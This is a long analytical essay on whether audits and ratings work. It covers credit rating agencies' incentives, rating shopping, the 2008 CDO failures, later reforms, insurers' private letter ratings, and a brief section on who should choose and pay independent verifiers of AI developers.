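Maltby also gives counterexamples. In the mid-nineteenth century, the many small shareholders of cotton companies in Oldham, in the north of England, chose amateur auditors from among themselves and relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers printed. In 1997 an Ernst & Young audit disclosed lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam, even though Nike had commissioned and paid for it. One such case refutes the claim that audits only ever provide comfort, but we can't infer from it how often they do anything else.

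She ends by accusing Power's admirers of being professionals furious at being held accountable. That may be true of some of them, but people can resent an audit and still describe it correctly. A more useful criticism is that much of this literature is by academics writing about audits of academics, who are not typical auditees.

The best reply is probably to give up the sweeping version. Hood and colleagues asked how much auditing there is, but a decline in the number of audits would not show that the remaining ones work. Claims about decoupling and diverted effort concern particular organisations, where researchers can check them. Some of Power's own later work is on this smaller scale. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* accepts that theories about legitimacy explain why organisations adopt doubtful practices better than they explain why auditing persists despite so much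 criticism. It looks for an explanation in the audit trail, arguing that routinely producing records shapes the outlook of the people who do it. Others have kept the broad claim, including Shore and Wright (2015), who in *Audit Culture Revisited* still describe the spread of auditing and ranking as one of the defining features of contemporary governance.

### What this view predicts

If audits become ends in themselves, audit scores should rise while independent measures of safety stay flat or fall. An independent measure is one that the firm doesn't compile and that nobody uses to judge the firm. Hospital records of injured workers would be better than the firm's own accident book, unless a regulator used them to rank firms.

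If audit scores rise and injuries stay the same, the audits have wasted money. If injuries rise too, the firm has probably taken effort from something that mattered, and a researcher should be able to find the neglected work. Sceptics would also expect activity to surge before each visit and fade afterwards. They would expect stricter auditors to produce better records but no fewer injuries, whereas defenders of certification expect stricter auditors to produce safer firms. The sceptics would be wrong about any scheme in which injuries fell as scores rose and unaudited work did not suffer, provided the firms had not already been improving.

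However, flat injury figures are easy to over-interpret. At a plant with 50 workers, like the one described earlier, chance could hide even a halving of the risk for several years, so a fair test needs many plants.

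## The case that accuracy depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Some people, many of them economists who study credit ratings, think that two audits of the same plant against the same standard can differ greatly in accuracy, depending on what each auditor stands to gain or lose by its verdict. Defenders and sceptics, by contrast, tend to make claims about audits in general.

Credit rating agencies grade bonds and other debt by how likely the borrower is to repay. The organisation selling the debt, called the issuer, usually pays for the grade. After many securities with the top grade, AAA, collapsed in 2007 and 2008, economists began to model why an agency might knowingly give too high a grade.

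### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a plant is unsafe, and the plant will pay only for a pass. A false pass brings the auditor a gain now. It also brings some chance that the truth comes out, in which case customers stop trusting the auditor and it loses its future earnings. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest when

gain from the false pass < chance of exposure × future earnings lost

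Suppose the gain is 2 and the auditor makes a profit of 1 a year. It treats next year's profit as worth 0.9 today, the following year's as worth 0.81, and so on, so all its future profits together are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The table shows what the auditor does in four situations.

| | Gain | Chance of exposure | Future earnings lost | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure unlikely | 2 | 10% | 9 | 0.9 | Cheats |
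| Exposure more likely | 2 | 30% | 9 | 2.7 | Honest |
| A boom doubles the gain | 4 | 30% | 9 | 2.7 | Cheats |
| Exposure comes ten years later | 2 | 30% | 3.1 | 0.9 | Cheats |

With a gain of 2 and prompt exposure, the auditor switches to honesty when the chance of exposure passes 2/9, or about 22%.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this trade-off more fully. A rating agency gets an imperfect private signal of whether an investment is good or bad and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so it never pays for a bad one. The agency reports truthfully if its fee is smaller than what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation, and otherwise rates every investment as good. Some investors recognise this, but others take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage someone else's money and gain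 little by checking. The more investors trust ratings, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer, and the more likely the agency is to inflate it.

Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can tell whether the rating agency lied or made an honest mistake, which they admit is somewhat extreme. An auditor whose client has an accident can often claim that the plant looked fine on the day of the audit. The auditor is therefore exposed only if an accident happens and someone traces it to the audit. If an unsafe plant has a 20% chance of a serious accident while anyone still remembers the audit, and investigators blame the auditor half the time, the chance of exposure is 10%. The chance would be even lower for disasters that happen once in several decades, so an auditor's fear for its reputation probably does least to keep it honest about the accidents people most want to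 prevent.

Credit rating agencies' incentive to inflate ratings also changes over time. In a boom, fewer borrowers default, so fewer inflated ratings come to light, and issuers bring more business. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* adds that competition for analysts and expectations about the future also affect the value of an agency's reputation.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that concern for reputation is enough to keep a rating agency accurate only if the agency earns a large enough share of its income from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main business, it is too lax at least some of the time, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. An agency may earn trust by being accurate and then make money from that trust by selling inflated ratings, so a good record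 is not in itself a reason to rely on its next verdict.

In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley blame unsound ratings on regulators' growing reliance on them, not on the fact that issuers pay. They show how reputation can keep ratings sound when issuers pay, as one would expect if the future earnings at stake are large enough. Regulators' reliance on ratings could weaken the effect of reputation. If the law lets a pension fund buy only highly rated bonds, or lets a shop sell only certified e-bikes, buyers need the certificate whether or not they believe it. An auditor could then keep its customers even after a scandal, unless someone took away its licence.

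An inaccurate audit can be exposed before a disaster happens. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, model a market where investors trade credit risk after the agency has published its rating. The price gives the public another source of information about that risk, and the more informative it is, the more reason the agency has to be accurate. Safety certificates can rarely be checked against a market price, but a second measurement or a whistleblower might have a similar effect.

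### Shopping for verdicts

Certificates can be too generous even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each give a plant a score that is right on average but includes random error. If the plant sees all three scores and publishes only the highest, the published score will on average be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of that error.

For example, suppose a plant deserves 60 points, the pass mark is 70, and auditors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of three scores averages about 68.5. Each auditor has a 16% chance of passing the plant by mistake, but the chance that at least one of the three does is 40%.

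Skreta and Veldkamp used this idea in 2009 to explain why the upward bias in credit ratings had appeared only recently, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complex. Honest agencies mostly agree about a simple asset, so the issuer gains little by asking several. The agencies' estimates of a complex asset are further apart, and the highest is further from the truth. In the plant example, reducing the standard deviation from 10 points to 5 cuts the chance of finding at least one pass from 40% to 7%. Auditors of a new technology, who have not yet agreed how to test it, would presumably differ a good deal.

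Careful readers could allow for auditor shopping if they knew how many auditors the plant had approached, but they usually don't. Bolton and colleagues quote a president of the rating agency Moody's, who said in 2008 that there was a lot of ratings shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal but had not been hired to rate it.

Shopping for a favorable audit costs less if the firm pays only when it passes. In the earlier example, an unsafe firm that paid the strict auditor for every attempt gained nothing on average, because a 20% chance of a certificate worth 100 just covered the fee of 20. If the firm owes the fee only when it passes, each attempt is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 on average, so it has a reason to keep trying until it gets a certificate.

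More competition among auditors can therefore make things worse. Bolton and colleagues find that over a broad range of conditions, the market as a whole does better with one rating agency than with two, although two ratings could in principle give investors more information. But the effect of competition depends on the details of the market. In their earlier model of banks that recommend their own products to investors, competition reduced overselling because the banks needed to distinguish themselves from one another.

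### Competing verifiers for AI

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (July 2026), the policy analyst Keller Scholl argued that verifiers in Fathom's proposed marketplace would compete on speed and price rather than thoroughness. A verifier that did more than the government's minimum would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so developers would go elsewhere.

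Scholl compares them to the credit rating agencies before 2008. If an agency's analyst thought a package of loans did not deserve the top rating, he writes, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval too. But the penalties for inflating ratings were years away and never threatened their survival, while turning down the business would have immediately reduced their market share. This is close to the last row of the table above, where a ten-year delay was enough to make cheating profitable.

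Scholl doubts that customers would insist on strict verifiers for AI, because developers and their customers would not bear all the harm. Someone buying a building has more reason to insist, because they want it to survive a fire. Some AI customers might even see minimal compliance as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the reason for having a market. Fathom's proposal relies on competition to produce better ways of measuring safety, and a verifier that gets its clients by lottery gains nothing from better methods.

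The dilemma may be less severe than he suggests. A government could assign verifiers at random but give more work to those that found problems others had missed, so that verifiers competed to satisfy the government instead of the developers. But the government would need to know which verifier was right, which is hard for accidents that have not happened yet.

People who favour verification organisations point out how little outsiders can learn without them. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets, wrote in Fortune after hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). They argue that the public knew of these incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have found them. Fathom adds that AI moves too fast and is too complex for most government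 regulators to oversee. These seem good reasons for someone outside the company to look, but they do not show that the company should choose who does it.

Clark and Hadfield's original proposal offers a better answer to Scholl, since governments could revoke a lenient regulator's licence. Scholl doubts that they would carry out such threats. Clients abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. If only a handful of AI verifiers were qualified, governments would face the same problem from the start.

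### Changing what the auditor stands to gain

Philanthropists and AI companies currently pay for most outside assessments of AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may become rubber stamps. They suggest other sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence about how well each would work. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves open the question of who should pay auditors, which Scholl would probably consider the most important part of the design.

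Changing who pays the assessor might not be enough. AI companies take part in assessments voluntarily, so even an assessor funded entirely by donations may lose access to the next model if it publishes something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want standard contract terms that prevent auditor shopping, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

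The table lists the main remedies, with the incentive each one changes and a likely weakness.

| Remedy | Incentive it changes | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Leniency no longer attracts clients | Neither does skill |
| Payment from a pool or levy | The auditee can't reward a pass | Whoever runs the pool may prefer cheap audits |
| Payment by insurers | A false pass costs the payer money | Insurers care only about losses they cover |
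| Upfront fees | The auditor earns as much for a refusal as for a pass | It also earns as much for careless work |
| Compulsory publication of all verdicts | Auditees can't hide refusals | They may sound out auditors informally first |
| Back-checks | A false pass is more likely to come to light | The second examiner has to be trustworthy too |
| Liability | A false pass costs the auditor more | An auditor can't pay more than it has |
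| Rotation | Keeping one client happy is worth less | New auditors know the client less well |
| Public inspector of auditors | Bad audits can cost an auditor its licence | The inspector may hesitate to close a large firm |

Paying rating agencies upfront can make other safeguards necessary. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main agencies under which issuers would pay before the agency did its initial analysis. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still keep a bad rating from being published unless publication is compulsory. Even then, if the agency can decide how hard to work, it has no reason to make an effort once it has been paid. Its ratings become no better than chance, and issuers stop hiring it. Bolton and colleagues conclude that a regulator would have to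 oversee the agencies' methods as well. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) also studies agencies whose effort nobody can observe, and compares contracts in which the firm, its investors or a planner acting in the public interest orders the rating.

Changing who pays may not help if the new payer also profits from generous verdicts. Mathis and colleagues favour a "platform-pays" model, in which a trading platform would pay the rating agency instead of the issuer. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, find that a platform that rates its own sellers and takes a commission on their sales has an incentive to inflate the ratings. A trading platform might have a similar interest if it earned more when investors bought more.

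Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, as the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories did. But insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI-related risks from their policies, and an insurer has little reason to pay for audits of a risk it doesn't cover. A large enough catastrophe would also cost more than any insurer could pay.

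Back-checks and penalties can partly replace each other. Take the auditor that gains 2 from a false pass and has a 10% chance of losing future earnings of 9. Suppose a second examiner repeats a random selection of its audits and catches 80% of the false passes among them. Repeating slightly more than 17% of the audits would be enough to keep the auditor honest. A fine of more than 11 on exposure would also be enough, without any back-checks. Real penalties may be far too small to deter false passes. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. American rating agencies, according to Bolton and colleagues, had won most of the lawsuits against them, partly by arguing that ratings were free speech.

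Rotation makes each client less valuable to its auditor. A client that brings in a profit of 1 a year is worth 9 in future profits to an auditor who expects to keep it indefinitely, but only about 2.4 to one who must give it up after three more years. Rotation also raises the chance of exposure, because the next auditor may discover what the last one ignored.

Brundage and colleagues model their public inspector on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The inspector would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

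If accuracy depends on incentives, we should expect auditors to report more problems at similar factories once the factories stop choosing and paying them. When the audited company pays, auditors would be most lenient towards large and repeat clients, as Bolton and colleagues predict for rating agencies. A sceptic could accept both predictions and still expect that changing who chooses and pays auditors would not reduce accidents.

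## What credit ratings got right and wrong

Credit ratings are a good way to test these views because agencies have published them for more than a century and defaults are hard to hide. The three largest agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, grade borrowers and individual bonds with letters. S&P's highest grade is AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step on this finer scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB- or above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade, or "junk".

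S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) describes the agency's ratings as a view of how borrowers rank by their risk of default. A BBB company should default less often than a BB company, but S&P doesn't promise a particular default rate for either. The grade also doesn't cover whether the bond is fairly priced or easy to sell. Investors and regulators often want the default rate itself. For example, an insurer deciding how much money to hold against losses needs to know how many of its bonds are likely to default, and it can't work that out from a ranking alone.

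### How issuers came to pay and regulators came to rely

John Moody began selling books of bond ratings in 1909, and investors paid for ratings for about sixty years. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Nobody has established why they switched. One popular explanation is that photocopiers let investors share the books without paying for them. Another is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 frightened investors, so issuers became willing to pay for proof that they were sound.

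Regulators wrote ratings into their rules. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating books classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of recognised agencies, beginning with the big three, and used their ratings to help decide how much capital stockbrokers had to hold.

Rules that limit investors to highly rated bonds make a high rating valuable even if it gives investors no information. Suppose pension funds may buy only investment-grade bonds, and an agency raises an issuer's $200 million bond from BB+ to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. If the extra buyers let the issuer pay half a percentage point less in interest, the issuer saves $1 million a year, whether or not the agency was right.

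### The record on corporate bonds

Credit ratings have ranked companies well by their risk of default. The table shows S&P's figures for the percentage of companies at each grade that defaulted within a year.

| Grade at start of year | Average, 1981–2024 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AA | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| BBB | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
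| BB | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| B | 2.93 | 0.25 | 10.87 |
| CCC or lower | 26.12 | 15.24 | 49.46 |

On average, companies rated B have defaulted about twenty times as often as companies rated BBB. In both 2007, a calm year, and 2009, a crisis year, no grade had a lower default rate than the one above it. But the risk at each grade changed a great deal between those years. A company rated B in 2007 was less likely to default within the year than a company rated BBB in 2009.

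One-year figures make the agencies look somewhat better than they are, because they often downgrade a company when it is already in visible trouble. Of the rated companies that defaulted in 2024, 91.7% had a rating of CCC+ or below beforehand. S&P also reports a Gini ratio, which measures how well its ratings ranked companies by risk of default. A perfect ranking would score 100% and random ratings about zero. The average is 82.9% over one year and 71.7% over five, so the ratings are less accurate over longer periods but still far better than chance.

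S&P's next annual study, covering 2025, has similar results. Sheridan (2026), writing for an Australian bond dealer, cites its finding that 0.41% of A- bonds and 2.31% of BBB- bonds have historically defaulted within five years. No company with an investment-grade rating defaulted in 2025, although one that did default had held such a rating a year earlier. Defaults fell by 19% that year, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*, so it was a fairly easy test of the ratings.

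S&P compiles this record itself, but outsiders can check it against public defaults. A more serious limitation is that S&P counts each company once, whatever its size. Lehman Brothers had an investment-grade rating until it collapsed in 2008 owing about $144 billion, yet it counts the same as a small retailer. An investor who held bonds in proportion to how much each company owed could have lost far more than the table suggests.

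### Making a safe bond out of risky loans

Agencies did much worse with securities built from mortgages. A bank can pool mortgages and sell investors several claims, called tranches, on the payments. Holders of the senior tranche are paid first, and holders of the junior tranche take the first losses.

Suppose a pool contains two loans, each with a 10% chance of default. The junior claim fails if either loan defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the loans always default together, it fails 10% of the time, so tranching has not made it any safer than a single loan. Between these extremes, the chance that both default is 1% + 9% × *c*, where *c* is the correlation between the two defaults.

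| Correlation between defaults | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The average number of defaults is the same in every row. An agency could therefore judge each loan correctly and still underestimate the risk of the senior claim by a factor of ten. An agency rating a single company doesn't face this problem.

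Errors in the estimated default risk of each loan also grow. If each loan has a 20% chance of default rather than 10%, the senior claim fails 4% of the time even if the loans are independent, four times as often as expected. Banks then repeated the process, pooling tranches of many securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and dividing up the payments again. If the loans are independent, a claim that fails only when two of the 1% senior claims both fail has a 0.01% chance of failing. If each loan has a 20% chance of default, this rises to 0.16%, sixteen times as high. If each loan has a 10% chance of default but all four always default together, it rises to 10%, a thousand times the original estimate.

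American house prices fell almost everywhere at once from 2006 onwards, and mortgages that had looked unrelated began to default together. By the end of June 2009, agencies had downgraded 90% of the CDO tranches issued with AAA ratings between 2005 and 2007, according to figures from the economist Lawrence White that Bae, Driss and Roberts cite in their review of research on ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) counts about $520 billion of write-downs on structured securities at banks, insurers and asset managers.

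Many of the downgraded tranches kept paying, but AAA structured securities still defaulted about ten times as often as companies with the same rating. S&P Global gives five-year default rates of 3.49% for the securities and 0.34% for the companies.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), which defends having issuers pay for ratings, points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. This is a fair defence of the agencies' formal claim to rank risk, but it is less help to a pension fund that bought AAA mortgage securities because AAA bonds had hardly ever failed, or to a regulator that had let banks hold little capital against those securities.

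### Did payment by issuers inflate ratings?

Many people blamed inflated ratings on the fact that issuers paid the agencies. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, wrote that few disinterested observers doubted that inflated ratings and conflicts of interest had made the crisis significantly worse. Moody's employees testified in Congress that after the company listed its shares, it pressed staff to think about revenue and market share. But by the time of the crisis, issuers had been paying for more than thirty years, and corporate ratings had continued to predict defaults over that period. Payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation, though it may do more harm when assets are complex, as Skreta and Veldkamp argued.

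The switch from charging investors to charging issuers gives the most direct test of whether who pays affects ratings. Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and many bonds had a rating from both. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, but they rose after it began charging issuers, and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances is unlikely to explain the change, because both agencies were rating the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect larger fees or because the bonds were of lower quality.

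S&P's higher ratings look like inflation, but they could also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies predicted defaults more accurately and sooner once they charged issuers, relative to agencies that investors paid. Perhaps companies shared more information with the agencies they paid, and S&P's earlier ratings had been too low. Comparing S&P with Moody's can't settle this by itself, because Moody's was charging issuers throughout. Showing inflation would require evidence that the bonds later defaulted more often than bonds with the same grade should. The 1970s data are therefore better evidence that payment changes ratings than that it makes them worse.

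S&P and Moody's had long dominated corporate bond ratings when Fitch became a serious third competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies raised their ratings, and those ratings matched the market's own pricing of risk less closely. The ratings also became worse at predicting default, which rules out the possibility that companies had simply become safer.

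Fitch did not win business at random, however. If it grew fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway, the comparison would overstate the effect of competition. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) tried to correct for such differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and higher ratings. This leaves the effect of competition on corporate ratings unclear.

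Competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors, seems to have improved S&P's ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, although its customers still paid it in the same way. CFA Institute's summary of the study, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014), adds that the market reacted more when S&P changed a rating. Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that investors were already watching closely, which could have made S&P more careful anyway. But the result fits the idea that an agency is more careful when someone else is likely to expose its mistakes.

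Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. Investors could not have told which agency to trust from who paid it, which suggests that payment by issuers was not the main problem.

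An investor who already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it, and one who has bet against it gains. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings tended to favour their client's position. The bias was smaller when the company being rated had more sophisticated investors. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a warning that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

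### An honest mistake about house prices

Perhaps the agencies simply got house prices wrong, along with nearly everyone else. An honest analyst could have made that mistake. For example, suppose house prices hold up in nine years out of ten, when each loan has a 5% chance of default, and fall in the other year, when the chance is 55%. Each loan still defaults 10% of the time on average, and within any one year the two loans are independent.

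| | Each loan defaults | Senior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prices hold up | 5% | 0.25% |
| Prices fall | 55% | 30.25% |
| Average over all years | 10% | 3.25% |

An analyst who had data only from good years would estimate the chance of failure at 0.25%. The correct average is thirteen times as high, and in a slump nearly a third of the senior claims fail. Independence would not help an auditor whose records contain no example of the danger.

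The banks' own losses are some evidence that the mistake was honest. *Credit Rating Crisis* reports about $209 billion in write-downs at North American banks. Firms that packaged mortgages would presumably not have kept so many securities they knew were bad, although individual bankers could earn bonuses on a deal years before it lost money.

To separate bias from honest error, a researcher can compare an agency's ratings with the output of its own methods. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, did this for 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often departed from its main model in the issuer's favour. According to their working paper, the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied, and the model's direct output was more accurate than the agency's ratings. The adjustments were biggest for CDOs where the model implied only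 a small AAA tranche, and CDOs with bigger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. A wrong assumption about house prices can't explain this pattern, because that assumption was already in the model.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. The ratings division graded new CDOs, and the surveillance department monitored them afterwards. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs for which it had been more generous were more likely to be downgraded later. If the ratings division had followed the surveillance department's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key criteria.

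*Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than AAA tranches with only one rating. If issuers had merely picked the most lenient honest rating, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, since two honest agencies had approved them. The agencies also tended to adjust their results upwards when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that the agencies bent their judgements. Issuers may also have shopped for ratings, but that doesn't explain the higher default rate.

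The agencies were biased, but most of the failure would probably have happened even if unbiased staff had applied the same models. About four fifths of the CDOs would still have passed under the surveillance department's procedures, and most of the AAA debt would have qualified under the model without any adjustment. Yet nine tenths of the AAA tranches from the last years of the boom lost their rating.

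These studies can't measure how far incentives shaped the models. An agency that adopted gloomier assumptions about house prices in 2005 would have approved less AAA debt than its competitors and lost business to them. That could discourage agencies from re-examining their assumptions even if nobody believed they were wrong. The crisis therefore gives some support to the incentive view, but even if the way agencies were paid had been fixed, someone would still have needed to ask what happens when house prices fall.

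### What reform changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told US federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. It also created an office within the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year. Neither change stopped issuers from choosing and paying the agencies that rated them.

Senator Al Franken proposed a bolder plan, in which a board would assign a rating agency to each new structured security. The Senate voted for it, but the final law replaced it with a study and left the decision to the SEC, which has not adopted the plan. As a result, nobody has tested this remedy, the one the incentive view most clearly recommends, on American credit ratings.

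Congress also tried to make the agencies more liable for their ratings. Dodd-Frank removed their protection from certain lawsuits when issuers included ratings in offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include them. New asset-backed securities had to include ratings, so the market for them briefly froze until the SEC said it would not enforce that requirement. An examiner that everyone depends on can sometimes avoid liability by threatening to stop work.

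The European Union began requiring agencies to register in 2009, and since 2011 a single EU authority has supervised them. Rules from 2013 require issuers of structured securities to get two ratings and, for some securities built from other securities, to rotate agencies. They also let investors sue an agency that breaks the rules deliberately or through gross negligence. It is hard to tell how much these changes improved ratings, because the most troublesome products nearly disappeared after the crisis and there has been no comparable fall in house prices since.

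### Private ratings of insurers' bonds

Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to drop ratings, but in America the states regulate insurers. The states' rules, which they coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), still depend heavily on ratings. Under a system that dates from 2004, a bond rated by a recognised agency usually gets the equivalent official grade automatically. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 152,000 securities were graded this way in 2024. The grade determines how much capital an insurer must hold in case the bond loses value.

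Until 2021 these capital rules divided bonds into six classes, and an insurer held the same percentage of capital against an AAA bond as against an A- bond. The NAIC then introduced twenty grades. If ratings are accurate, the finer scale matches capital more closely to risk. It also gives an insurer a reason to care about almost every notch in a bond's rating.

Many of these ratings are now private letter ratings, which the agency discloses only to whoever pays for them. The usual justification is that borrowers want to keep sensitive information confidential. Bonds rated this way made up 9.7% of what American life insurers bought in one recent quarter, or nearly $30 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Almost 95% of them were rated the equivalent of investment grade.

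*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, examines why insurers buy private ratings, using a change in capital rules that the NAIC proposed in 2017. The change threatened some insurers with much larger increases in required capital than others. Those insurers expanded their use of private ratings more than the others did, although both groups should have expanded it at a similar rate if insurers wanted only confidentiality. Life insurers' total holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025.

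The economists then compared about 10,000 privately rated securities with a larger group of publicly rated ones. Insurers earned an extra 1.26 percentage points of interest on the private ones after adjusting for their characteristics, which suggests that investors considered them riskier than their grades implied. But part of the extra interest compensated insurers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, which ratings aren't meant to measure. Actual defaults are a better test, and privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable publicly rated ones. The economists equate that gap to ratings inflated by one notch. Among investment-grade bonds, the gap was 1.3 points, or about three notches.

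In this case the investors paid for the ratings. An investor who bears the losses normally wants an accurate rating, but an insurer benefits immediately from a generous one because it can hold less capital. The default may come years later or never, and policyholders could bear some of the loss. The payer's purpose in getting a rating seems to matter more than whether the payer is a buyer or a seller.

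A Columbia Business School study reached a similar conclusion, though it had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). It found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to become impaired as public ones with the same rating, though agencies downgraded the private ones less often. Institutional Investor's *Study Says Life Insurers May Need $4.5B More Capital* reports the study's estimate that insurers might need another $4.5 billion if private ratings carried the same capital charges as comparable public ones. That is just under 1% of the $481 billion of privately rated bonds the study counted for 2025, so the shortfall looks modest relative to the holdings, at least in ordinary times.

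An earlier NAIC analysis found a similar pattern in 109 securities that had moved in 2023 from the NAIC's own assessment to a private rating. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported that about 97% received a better grade, and the average improvement was 2.74 notches. However, insurers had little reason to switch unless they expected a better grade, so the securities that moved were probably those on which the two assessments differed most. The NAIC later withdrew the research, after what the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* describes as a strong backlash from private capital groups and newer rating agencies.

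Most of the loudest critics and defenders of private ratings have money at stake. KBRA, an agency that has defended them, published a rebuttal of the Columbia study, *Private Credit* (2026), subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing". When Fitch criticised private ratings, KBRA accused the large agencies of protecting themselves from competition. Both the accusation and Fitch's criticism may be correct.

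By contrast, *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) finds that life insurers with more private debt do not have a higher estimated risk of insolvency. It estimates each insurer's risk from financial ratios, debt levels, profits and past failures. The finding is somewhat reassuring, since inflated ratings on a small part of a portfolio need not endanger the whole company. But the estimates are based on the insurers' accounts, so if generous ratings make any of those accounts look healthier, they would also lower the estimated risk.

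Regulators don't necessarily do better by ignoring rating agencies. Basten and Kartasheva (2025) find that A.M. Best, which rates insurers, assessed their exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than regulators did in their capital rules. Some insurers needed to keep their rating and responded by managing those risks better, but many others accepted a downgrade and became riskier.

The NAIC has chosen to keep using ratings and check more of them. By summer 2026, its analysts could override the automatic grade, according to the minutes of the NAIC (2026). To do so, they must first assess the bond themselves and arrive at a grade at least three notches away. This should catch the worst cases, but it would miss an agency that inflated every rating by one or two notches. The NAIC is therefore also drafting a framework for examining the agencies as a whole, which it hopes to adopt by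 the end of 2026.

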